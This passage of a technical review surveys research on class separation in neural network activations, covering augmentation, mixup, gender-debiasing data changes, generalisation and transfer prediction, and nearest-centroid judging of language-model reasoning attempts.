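Augmentation matters most in self-supervised learning, where the network trains without labels. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar activations to copies of different images. A linear probe can often identify an image's class from these activations, even though the training objective doesn't use classes.

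One explanation is that copies of different images overlap. A tight crop of one dog may look much like a tight crop of another, so pulling together the copies of each dog's image also pulls the two dogs' images together. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports measurements that fit this explanation. With stronger augmentation, the closest images of the same class lay nearer to each other in SimCLR's activations, but the most dissimilar copies of a single image lay further apart.

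In experiments on synthetic data, *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) found that weak augmentation left activations within a class isolated from one another, while augmentation that was too strong mixed different classes.

Wang (2024), in *On Linear Separation Capacity of Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, worked out how close two classes can be in the original data and still become linearly separable. The model treats each class as a smooth surface with *d* dimensions, of which augmentation leaves only *d*ₛ unchanged. With *n* unlabelled examples, the smallest distance between the surfaces must be well above

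(log *n* / *n*)^(1/*d*) without augmentation, or (log *n* / *n*)^(1/*d*ₛ) with it

With 10,000 examples and 10 dimensions, 3 of which augmentation leaves unchanged, these thresholds are about 0.50 and 0.10, ignoring constant factors. Augmentation helps here because it identifies which differences the method should ignore. The proof assumes that altering an example never changes its class, and it applies to one mathematical method, not to the deep networks people usually train. It also shows only whether the classes become separable, not how large a separation score would be.

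In training with labels, augmentation may affect which concepts a network learns. In the theoretical model of *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025), each class has two features that identify it, and a network learns only one of them in ordinary training. If augmentation sometimes hides one, as a crop might cut off a car's wheels, the network learns both. The separation for "wheel" could then rise because the network has started to represent wheels, rather than because spread has fallen.

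### Training on blends

Mixup creates new training examples by blending two existing ones and their labels:

*x* = *λx*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*x*₂ and *y* = *λy*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*y*₂

With *λ* = 0.7, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label in the same proportions. Here the network trains on these blends, though researchers can also use blends to test a finished network.

*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares how mixup and label smoothing affect class clusters in a ResNet-152 that identifies 530 people from photographs of their faces. Label smoothing also softens the labels, by moving a little probability from the right class to all the others, but it doesn't blend the images. The paper uses cosine distances in the layer before the output.

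| Training | Distance within a class | Distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| Label smoothing | 0.06 | 0.93 | 15.5 |
| Mixup | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.9 |

Mixup made the clusters looser and brought them closer together, the opposite of what the usual account of augmentation predicts. The ratio fell by more than half, but accuracy on new images fell only from 96.4% to 94.6%. In another network, DenseNet-121, mixup raised accuracy from 97.1% to 97.8%.

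*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) also found that label smoothing tightens clusters, and noted that this virtually erases information about how an example relates to the other classes. In an ordinary network, an activation might show that a particular cat looks rather like a dog. With label smoothing, all cats lie at nearly the same point, so almost all of that information is lost, even though the separation between cats and dogs is larger.

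Other studies of mixup report different effects on the spread within classes. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) found that blending only the input images had no consistent effect on this spread, but blending the network's hidden activations greatly reduced it. *SynerMix* (2024) reports that blending activations of the same class raised accuracy and made clusters visibly tighter. Methods called "mixup" can therefore have opposite effects on separation.

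*Pushing Boundaries* (Fisher, Meng and Papyan, 2024) examined the activations of blended images. Blends of two images from the same class clustered tightly around the direction of that class's weight vector, and blends of different classes formed channels along the boundary between them. This need not contradict the looser clusters that Zhang and colleagues found, because Fisher and colleagues plotted blended training images and projected their activations onto a plane defined by three classes, which hides any spread in other directions.

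Mixup raised test accuracy by 0.5 to 9.9 percentage points in five of the six combinations of network and dataset, and lowered it by 0.9 points in the sixth. The comparison slightly favours mixup, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best with mixup and then used the same settings to train without it.

Mixup can also make a network rely on the wrong feature. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, proved that for certain data, linear models trained with mixup or label smoothing learn almost only the features that vary least within a class. In one experiment, they set a single colour value in the corner of each training image to 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and left the test images unchanged. Linear classifiers trained with mixup or label smoothing relied on this value and had high test error at every setting. Those trained with a penalty on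 large weights had much lower test error. A small neural network showed the same pattern on digits with faintly coloured backgrounds.

The two classes differ by 0.2 at the corner pixel, with no variation within either class, so the pixel's separation score, *d*′, is infinite. The shape of an aeroplane or a car varies far more between photographs, but it is still present in the test images.

### Paraphrased biographies

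Direct measurements of separation are harder to find for text. The two most detailed studies of augmented or rebalanced text used probes to measure how decodable a concept was, but did not report the distance between concept and baseline centroids.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half the people. They tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

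With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in a different order, they answered 96.6% correctly. Rewording alone raised accuracy to 41%. Repeating the same sentences in five different orders raised it to 70%, but putting each person's sentences in a single random order lowered it to 4.4%.

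To find out why, the researchers trained probes to predict each fact from the last layer's activations at several points in the biography. The probes were linear except for a small adjustment to the token vectors. In a model trained on one biography per person, probes could barely predict the employer until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped from about 2% to nearly 100%. In a model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly when the model had seen little more than the person's name and none of the facts.

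The likely explanation is that the single biography always gave the facts in the same order, so the model could predict the employer from the birth date, university and subject that came before it. A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" gives only the name. The exception was birth date, which came straight after the name in every biography. Models trained on one biography per person answered 33% of questions about it correctly, which supports this explanation.

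Allen-Zhu and Li then gave the models only a name. Across kinds of augmentation, the accuracy with which probes read a fact from the name closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions about that fact. This is one of the clearest cases in which decodability correlates with behaviour, partly because they probed the position that the questions depend on. Probing only the word before the employer's name would have shown near-perfect decodability in every model, including those that could hardly answer a question.

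Models could reach high accuracy without paraphrases of every person's biography. When the training data also included 100,000 other people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Including some of the questions in the original training, instead of leaving them for fine-tuning, gave 86.6% with a single biography per person. Both results suggest that varied data changes how a model stores facts in general. The models were small and trained on artificial text, but Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in a follow-up with 20 million people and a model of a billion parameters.

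Adding unrelated documents weakened the traces of narrow fine-tuning in Minder and colleagues' experiments. Paraphrasing is different because it repeats the same facts in new words.

### Balanced data and gender

Developers also alter training data to stop a model from using a concept. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They tried three changes to the data. Subsampling dropped examples until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, oversampling repeated examples to reach the same balance, and scrubbing deleted first names and gendered words such as "she" and "husband".

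They measured gender information by training a probe on growing portions of the data. The score is higher when the probe predicts gender better from fewer examples. One of their measures of bias is the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women in an occupation and how much more often the model recognises that occupation for women than for men. A value near 1 means that the gap favours women most in the occupations with the highest share of women.

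Finally, they froze the fine-tuned model and retrained only its last layer on the original, unbalanced data, to see whether the bias would return.

| Fine-tuning data | Gender information | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the bias but left most of the gender information in place, and retraining the last layer brought the bias back. Training on balanced data had evidently stopped the last layer from using gender information without removing it from the activations. Orgad and colleagues also froze RoBERTa's own weights and trained only the last layer on the subsampled data, which brought the bias down to 0.15, so behaviour can change without any change in separation.

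Oversampling doubled the gender information score but barely changed the bias. The doubled score is still below the 10.12 that RoBERTa scored before fine-tuning. A RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61, higher than the model fine-tuned on the original data, so a comparison with an untrained network is necessary here too.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that the amount of gender information in a model predicts how much bias will return. That holds for the rebound, which was large for subsampling and almost zero for scrubbing. But the two models ended up almost equally biased on this measure, at 0.70 and 0.71, although one contained twice as much gender information as the other. Across all models, gender information explained about 5% of the variation in this measure before the last layer was retrained and 30% afterwards.

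The link was much stronger in a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy". Here the researchers used augmentation in the strict sense, by adding copies of the training texts with male terms replaced by female ones. Gender information fell from 1.98 to 1.50, and the gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 6.6 points to 2.3. When they retrained the last layer on the original data, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the model without augmentation, so most of the improvement lasted.

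In this task, gender information accounted for 82% of the variation in the performance gap. That figure comes from many training runs but only four versions of the data, two with the swapped copies and two without, so it mainly reflects one large difference between two groups of models. Orgad and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite relation. Mendelson and Belinkov found that methods for stopping models from relying on misleading cues in their training data made those cues easier to extract from the activations.

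## Does separation predict accuracy on new data and new tasks?

If two image classifiers label all their training images correctly, the one that places the classes further apart tends to be more accurate on new images of the same classes, though not reliably. It is usually less accurate when the developer reuses its activations, without further training, to classify images from new classes.

### A competition without test data

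Entrants in a 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had to predict test accuracy from training data alone. Each entry was a program that took a trained image classifier and its training images and returned one number (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, 2020). The number had to rise with the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on new ones.

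*Gi and Pal Scores* (2021) counts 550 networks across the eight tasks. The organisers trained all of them until they made almost no training errors or reached a fixed training loss. Ranking them by the gap between training and test accuracy is therefore practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy, as *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out. Two networks with the same architecture and perfect training accuracy could still differ by up to 20 percentage points in accuracy on new images.

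The organisers scored the entries using conditional mutual information, which Mouton (2024) explains in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*. Plain rank correlation would have been a poor choice because, if deeper networks happened to have higher test accuracy, a measure that only reflected depth would correlate well with accuracy but be useless for choosing between two equally deep networks. The organisers instead chose two training settings, such as depth and learning rate, and grouped the networks that had the same values for both. For every pair of networks within a group, they recorded which had the larger gap and which had the larger value of the proposed measure. They then calculated the share of the uncertainty about the first comparison that knowing the second removed, averaged over the groups. They did this for every pair of settings, and the final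 score was the lowest result multiplied by 100.

In the simplest case, where a measure puts the same share *q* of pairs in the right order in every group, the score is

100 × (1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*))

The formula gives 0 for guessing (*q* = 0.5), 19 for getting 75% of pairs right, 53 for 90% and 100 for all of them. It gives the same result for *q* and 1 − *q*, so a measure that gets 90% of pairs wrong also scores 53. Mouton also reports a rank correlation, partly because it can show a negative relation.

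Natekar and Sharma won by multiplying two numbers. The first was the Davies–Bouldin index, which is low when classes are compact and far apart. The second was how often the network misclassified mixup images, which they made by blending pairs of training images in equal parts. Both images in a pair came from the same class, because a network that had never trained on blends would probably do badly on a blend of a cat and a dog, even if it did well on ordinary pictures.

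The table gives the scores for this product and for another of their measures, the estimated distance from blended images to the nearest decision boundary. Only the last four tasks counted towards the final ranking.

| Images | Type of network | Winning product | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-like | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| House numbers | Network in Network | 32.05 | 47.33 |
| CINIC-10 | Convolutional, with batch normalisation | 31.79 | 43.22 |
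| CINIC-10 | Convolutional, without batch normalisation | 15.92 | 34.57 |
| Flowers | Network in Network | 43.99 | 11.46 |
| Pets | Network in Network | 12.59 | 21.98 |
| Clothing | VGG-like | 9.24 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | Network in Network | 25.86 | 20.78 |

By the formula above, the winning score for flowers corresponds to ordering about 87% of pairs correctly, and the score for clothing to about 68%. The results vary a lot even on the same images. On CIFAR-10 the product scored 0.00 for one architecture and 25.86 for another, and on CINIC-10 its score was only half as high without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. A score of 0.00 means only that the measure was uninformative for at least one choice of two settings.

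It is hard to tell how much of the success came from separation. The mixup half of the product tests the network's answers and doesn't measure distance between activations. By itself, the Davies–Bouldin index in the first layer scored only 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 7.98 on house numbers. Three layers from the end, it scored 25.22 and 22.19, but Natekar and Sharma chose that layer with knowledge of these two tasks. For the hidden tasks, they used the first layer, which they thought safest when architectures vary, and did not report a score for the index alone. They avoided the layer just before the output because all the networks might have tight clusters there, whatever their test accuracy.

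Mouton later studied a related family of measures called margins, the distances from an input or its activation to the nearest decision boundary. Margins also predicted test accuracy in some settings but not in others. So far, measuring accuracy directly is still the best option for anyone who has labelled test images.

### The same classes in damaged pictures

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested whether separation could predict a network's accuracy on new, unlabeled images. They kept each network fixed and ran it on corrupted copies of its test set. For CIFAR-10, the copies covered 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity.

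Without labels, they grouped the images by the class that the network predicted. Their Dispersion Score is

log( Σ *m*ⱼ ‖*μ*ⱼ − *μ*‖² / (*k* − 1) )

where *μ*ⱼ is the centroid of the images assigned to class *j*, *m*ⱼ is the number of those images, *μ* is the mean of all the activations and *k* is the number of classes. The score rises as the centroids move away from the overall mean.

Averaged over three architectures, a straight line fitted to the Dispersion Score accounted for 97% of the variation in error between the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, 96% for CIFAR-100 and 97% for Tiny ImageNet. The network's average confidence in its answers, a common alternative, accounted for 92%, 94% and 73%. ProjNorm, which fine-tunes a copy of the network on the new images, did better than the Dispersion Score on CIFAR-100 (98.5%) but took over 30 times as long.

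The activations' distance from those of the training images predicted accuracy less well than separation did. By one measure, the activations for two corrupted datasets had shifted almost equally far (223.4 and 224.0), but the network classified 61% of the images correctly in one and 47% in the other. As with fine-tuning, a large shift can leave the gap between classes intact.

Xie and colleagues also measured how tightly the activations clustered around the centroid of their predicted class. This within-class compactness had almost no relation to the error of a ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so the predictive signal came from the distance between classes. They found this surprising, but it has plausible explanations. If corruption moves a cat image's activation into the region for dogs, the network classifies the image as a dog, and it no longer adds to the spread of the cat cluster.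 Corruption that pulls all activations towards the overall mean would also tighten the clusters, even if it made the images harder to classify.

The Dispersion Score doesn't divide by the spread at all, unlike most of the scores in this report. It can do without because it compares datasets within a single network, so the units stay the same. This also means that it can't show which of two networks is better. The theoretical argument that Xie and colleagues offer doesn't quite fit their finding. For two equally common classes, the error of the best possible classifier is at most

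2 / (4 + Δ)

where Δ is a distance between the classes, such as one based on the Mahalanobis distance. The bound falls as Δ grows, but a distance of that kind already takes the spread into account, so the bound can't explain why compactness didn't matter.

Part of the signal may also come from the network's decisions rather than from geometry. When the researchers grouped the activations with a clustering algorithm instead of by predicted label, the estimates got worse, especially with many classes. To turn the score into an error rate, a developer also needs some labelled datasets with similar corruption to fit the line relating score to error.

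### Better separated, less transferable

Developers often reuse a trained network for classes it wasn't trained on. In linear transfer, they train a linear probe for the new classes. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested how linear transfer depends on separation. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet with nine different objectives, eight networks for each, then tested linear transfer to eight other image collections.

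They computed separation in the layer before the output, using cosine distances:

class separation = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance between any two images)

Both averages give every class the same weight. The index is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart as images in general, and 1 if all activations in each class point in the same direction.

The standard objective, softmax cross-entropy, raises the probability of the right class. Among the alternatives, the logit penalty discourages large output scores, cosine softmax computes the scores from angles alone, and squared error moves the right class's score towards a fixed target and the others towards zero. The last three columns give accuracy on Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds) and Stanford Cars (196 kinds of car).

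| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Pets, linear | Cars, linear | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 92.0% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 92.9% | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 92.6% | 54.7% | 91.2% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 92.3% | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 91.1% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
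| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 84.7% | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Softmax had the lowest separation and the lowest ImageNet accuracy, but its activations worked best for most of the other tasks. Across the nine training objectives, class separation and average linear transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93. Higher separation didn't consistently raise ImageNet accuracy, since squared error separated the classes most but was not significantly more accurate than softmax.

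The objectives differ in many ways besides separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature in one of them, cosine softmax, which divides each cosine by the temperature to get the output score. A lead of 0.1 in cosine makes the right class about 22,000 times as probable as a rival at a temperature of 0.01, but only 3.5 times as probable at 0.08. At the higher temperature, the network therefore has to separate the classes more to reach the same confidence.

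| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 33.3% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

Between 0.04 and 0.08, accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, but accuracy on cars fell by 19 percentage points, a drop that someone choosing between these networks by ImageNet accuracy would have missed.

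The exception was Pets, where a little more separation than softmax produced gave slightly better results, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. In another test, Kornblith and colleagues discarded the networks' last layers and trained new ones to recognise the original ImageNet classes from 40,000 images. The networks with more separation did substantially better. They describe such networks as overfit to the training classes rather than to the training images.

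Fine-tuning the whole network on the new task almost erased the differences. Average accuracy across the eight collections then ranged from 85.1% to 86.4% for the nine objectives, and squared error, which had been 45 points behind softmax on cars, matched it. The objectives had produced similar activations in the first two-thirds of the network and differed only in the later layers, which change a lot during fine-tuning. The information needed to recognise cars was evidently still available in the earlier layers, or easy to relearn.

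### Why collapse helps one task and hurts the next

Neural collapse is the extreme form of class separation. Every activation lies at its class's centroid, the centroids are equally far apart at the widest angle that all pairs can share, and each class's weight vector lines up with its centroid. Papyan and colleagues' classifiers approached this state.

The widest angle follows from a short calculation. Measure *K* centroids from their overall mean, and suppose that they have length 1 and the same cosine *c* between every pair. They must add up to zero, so

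0 = ‖sum of centroids‖² = *K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c*, which gives *c* = −1/(*K* − 1)

The cosine between any two class centroids is −0.11 with 10 classes and about −0.001 with 1,000, so the centroids of a classifier with many classes end up almost at right angles to one another.

This arrangement does no harm on the training task. Photographs of convertibles can all have the same activation because they all need the same label, and the arrangement leaves the most room for error before a new photograph is misclassified. But no classifier built on those activations could tell one make of convertible from another.

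Real networks collapse only partway, so differences can shrink without disappearing. Suppose the second coordinate of the round clouds distinguishes makes of car, and training shrinks it tenfold. A new linear classifier can undo this by multiplying that coordinate by ten. The information is lost only if the differences between makes become small compared with unrelated variation in the same direction. Kornblith and colleagues also penalized large weights in their new classifiers, which discourages such rescaling and could explain part of the drop in accuracy. This effect should be small, though, because they chose the penalty's strength on held-out data.

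*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer network after one step of training. It predicts that two new classes will be well separated if they resemble different training classes, and hard to separate if they resemble the same one. Both effects grow stronger as the resemblance gets closer. A network that has learned "convertible" as a single class should therefore struggle to separate two models of convertible, while a dog breed that was itself a training class should be easy to separate from other breeds. The theory covers a far simpler network than a ResNet, but it fits the results for both the cars and the pets.

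Changing the activations more during training can improve transfer to new classes, but too much change can harm it. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) used a scale factor to control how much a network's inner layers changed in training compared with its last layer. As they raised this factor, accuracy improved on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Linear transfer to CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes from those in CIFAR-10, also improved at first, but dropped sharply at the highest settings. A test on corrupted images alone would have missed this drop, because those images have the same labels as the originals.

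### Measuring what is left inside a class

Developers may not yet know the new classes when they choose a network to reuse. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements on the training classes that would predict how well a network would transfer to new ones.

A straight boundary can usually still divide two well-separated classes after their activations are projected onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension *N* is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time, so classes that need only 10 dimensions are better separated than classes that need 15. A probe finds the best direction for telling classes apart, whereas the critical dimension reflects how separable they are on average over random projections. Dividing the number of classes by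 *N* gives the manifold capacity, which is higher for better-separated classes.

The critical dimension depends on three other quantities. With *P* classes,

*N* = *P* × *D* / (*Ψ* × (1 + 1/*R*²))

The effective dimension *D* is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies in ways that affect the boundary. For a spherical class unrelated to the others, *D* is the dimension of the sphere. The effective radius *R* is the size of this variation relative to the class's centre. The utility *Ψ* lies between 0 and 1. It falls when a class becomes more compact without becoming correspondingly easier to separate, and approaches 0 when each class collapses to a point.

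To compute them, the researchers draw a random vector *t* many times. Each time, they find the point in each class that matters most for separating the classes in that random view. These anchor points resemble the borderline examples that determine the boundary of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. Each anchor point is the sum of a centre, which is the average anchor point of its class, and a displacement from that centre. Three averages then suffice:

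- *a* is the average squared length of the part of *t* that lies in the space spanned by the anchor points, and equals *N*
- *b* is the same average using only the displacements
- *c* also uses the displacements, but counts them for less when the centres are large

From these, *D* = *b*/*P*, *R*² = *c*/(*b* − *c*) and *Ψ* = *c*/*a*. Putting them into the formula for *N* gives back *a*.

Chou and colleagues trained five types of image classifier on CIFAR-10, with four learning rates, four strengths of weight penalty, three random seeds and two optimisers. All the networks had over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. The researchers then tested linear transfer to CIFAR-100 and, for some networks, to downsized ImageNet images.

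Accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlated only weakly and inconsistently with transfer. Effective dimension and utility were strong predictors across architectures, and so was the participation ratio, the simpler measure of effective dimension described earlier. Higher values of all three went with better transfer. A measure of neural collapse was a less consistent predictor. Computing the markers on training images gave similar results, so the method doesn't require held-out data.

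The recommended network keeps more variation within each class but uses its compression efficiently. It does not necessarily have the least separation, because a larger *D* makes classes harder to separate while a larger *Ψ* makes them easier to separate. The rule applies only to networks that have already learned the original task about equally well, because untrained networks also have a very high effective dimension but transfer badly.

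The markers did not carry over to corrupted images, where ordinary test accuracy was the best, though imperfect, predictor of which network would do well. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' success with corrupted images, because they compared datasets for one network, while Chou and colleagues compared networks.

### Twenty architectures, two sets of weights

The more practical test used 20 architectures for which the PyTorch software library offers two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer set always has higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted that one set would transfer better than the other if its effective dimension and utility were both higher by more than the measurement error, and made no prediction otherwise. They checked the predictions with linear transfer to nine image collections, including flowers, food, aircraft and skin lesions.

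In RegNet X 1.6GF, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7%, but linear transfer accuracy fell from 54.0% to 40.5% on cars and from 40.4% to 23.0% on aircraft. The markers correctly favoured the older weights for eight of the nine collections. In MobileNet V3, the older weights had an effective dimension of 13.07 and a utility of 0.956, compared with 10.06 and 0.924 for the newer ones. If the effective radius were 1 in both, the critical dimension for two classes would be 13.7 for the older weights and 10.9 for the newer. So the newer weights would separate ImageNet classes better, but they transferred worse to seven of the nine collections.

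Overall, the predictions were right in 92 of 126 cases, or 73%. Chou and colleagues compare this with 37% for choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy, but the two figures seem to cover different sets of architectures. The 126 cases come from the 14 architectures for which the results list a prediction, while 37% matches 67 of 180 cases, which would cover all 20. A count from the published results for the same 14 architectures shows that the more accurate version transferred better in only about 32% of cases.

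Always choosing the older, less accurate weights is a harder baseline to beat. By the same count, it would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases, or 67%. The markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, so their whole advantage over this baseline comes from the remaining one, Wide ResNet-50, where they favoured the newer weights and were right in eight of nine cases. They did worst on the largest vision transformer, where they were right in one of nine.

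The six architectures whose markers did not clearly differ between the older and newer weights provide some further evidence for the markers. If the 37% covers all 20 architectures, the newer weights transferred better in about half of the cases for these six, so there was no clear difference in transfer either. But the architectures are not independent tests, since eight of the other 14 belong to the RegNet family.

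The specific theory behind effective dimension and utility seems to matter less than the general idea. Simpler markers, including the average distance within a class and a measure of neural collapse, were right in 62% to 76% of cases when used alone or in pairs.

These markers probably predict transfer better than ImageNet accuracy does because they measure how much the network preserves differences within each class. A new classifier needs those differences, but two networks can have the same accuracy even if one has discarded nearly all of them. Once several networks are all good at the original task, further gains in accuracy may also come from discarding these differences, in which case the most accurate network would transfer worse.

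A correlation across networks can't show that compression causes poor transfer. The newer PyTorch weights often came from a different training recipe, with stronger augmentation or label smoothing, and the recipe could have changed both the geometry and the transfer accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues' temperature experiment is stronger causal evidence because only one setting changed, but that setting still affected the whole course of training. A better test would add a term to the objective that preserves variation within classes, and check whether transfer improves at the same accuracy on the original task.

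Chou and colleagues leave such interventions to future work, but they cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who found that encouraging diverse and uncorrelated features improved out-of-distribution performance in image and video classification. They also cite Galanti and colleagues (2022), who found that neural collapse can extend to new classes if the network has trained on enough classes, with many examples of each. This complicates the case against compression, because the new classes would then form their own tight clusters, which a new classifier could separate easily.

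The choice between the two sets of weights also matters less when developers can train the whole network. Chou and colleagues fully fine-tuned both versions on flowers and cars, and the two reached similar final accuracy, although the older version sometimes improved faster at the start.

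## Does the position of a single input predict what the model will do with it?

A company that wants to block dangerous requests before its language model answers them has to judge each request separately. Comparisons between whole networks, datasets or concepts can't show which requests are dangerous.

The simplest rule stores the two centroids and assigns a new activation *h* to the nearer one. It predicts the concept if

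‖*h* − *μ*₁‖² < ‖*h* − *μ*₀‖²

The ‖*h*‖² terms cancel, which leaves

(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) · *h* > ½(‖*μ*₁‖² − ‖*μ*₀‖²)

The rule is therefore a linear probe along the difference-of-means direction, with its threshold halfway between the centroids. If both sets are normally distributed with equal spread along that direction, the probe classifies a fraction Φ(*d*′/2) of inputs correctly, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. That is 69% for a *d*′ of 1, 84% for a *d*′ of 2, and 98% for the round clouds, whose *d*′ is 4.24.

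This rule always picks one of the two sets. The point (3, 40) is slightly nearer to the concept centroid (3, 10) than to the baseline centroid (0, 10), but it is about 30 units from both and probably belongs to neither set. A second rule therefore flags any input that lies far from every centroid.

### Right and wrong attempts at a problem

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the nearest-centroid rule to judge whether a language model had solved a problem correctly. The models it tested write their reasoning between two markers before they answer. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the activation at the opening marker from the activation at the closing marker, so that the difference would reflect the reasoning more than the question. This gave each attempt one difference vector per layer.

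They averaged these vectors over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect attempts at mathematics problems, which gave a success centroid and a failure centroid at each of the *L* layers. The distance from a new attempt with differences *a* to a centroid *v* is

(1/*L*) Σ ‖*a*ₗ − *v*ₗ‖

and the attempt counts as correct if the success centroid is nearer.

The distance between the two centroids grew with depth and usually peaked in the last layers. Liang and colleagues didn't divide this distance by the spread, so it may have grown only because activations tend to get longer in later layers. Their two-dimensional plots are better evidence of separation, because the two kinds of attempt largely overlap in early layers and form compact clusters in the last ones.

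The table shows how often the rule correctly judged attempts at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For comparison, GPT-4o judged the attempts from the final answer alone, and it did worse when the reasoning was included. The last column is derived from how often each model solves the problems.

| Attempts by | Test | Nearest centroid | GPT-4o | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
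|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 80.9% | 58.6% | 55.0% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 85.2% | 59.2% | 65.0% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 81.1% | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2025 | 77.7% | 73.0% | 75.4% |

The rule did far better than guessing for Nemotron but only about two points better for Polaris. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is also much weaker at mathematics than current models.

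Some of the success with Nemotron may reflect problem difficulty. Correct attempts come disproportionately from easy problems, so the centroids may partly separate easy problems from hard ones. A second test removes this effect by comparing 64 attempts at the same problem, ranked by their distance to the success centroid. It also includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Test | Average attempt | Nearest attempt | Majority of all 64 | Majority of nearest 16 |
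|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 66.7% | 56.7% | 70.0% |
| | AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| | GPQA | 41.9% | 46.5% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| | AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| | GPQA | 55.2% | 52.5% | 56.6% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| | AIME 2025 | 75.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
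| | GPQA | 54.9% | 56.6% | 61.1% | 62.6% |

Voting among the nearest 16 attempts never did worse than voting among all 64, so the distance contains information about correctness beyond the difficulty of the problem. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the largest gain, from 56.7% to 70.0%, is four problems. For Polaris on GPQA, the attempt nearest the success centroid was right less often than an average attempt. Ranking attempts by the model's own confidence did about as well for DeepSeek-8B, but worse for the two smaller models.

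The rule was less accurate outside mathematics. With new centroids computed from questions about subjects such as law, finance and physics, it classified about 60% of attempts correctly. Nemotron's test set for these subjects apparently contained 1,263 correct and 2,737 incorrect attempts. If so, labeling every attempt "incorrect" would have been right 68% of the time.

Ranking also helped little in two models trained to imitate correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues suggest that such models never learn to represent errors distinctly. Their comparison covers only four models, and some differences amount to a single AIME problem.

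The result also depends on where in the text the researcher records the activation. *Right Makes Might* (2026) compares ten attempts by Qwen3-4B at each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Just before the model began writing its answer, pairs of correct attempts had more similar activations than other pairs. Just before it wrote the digits, nearly all pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1.

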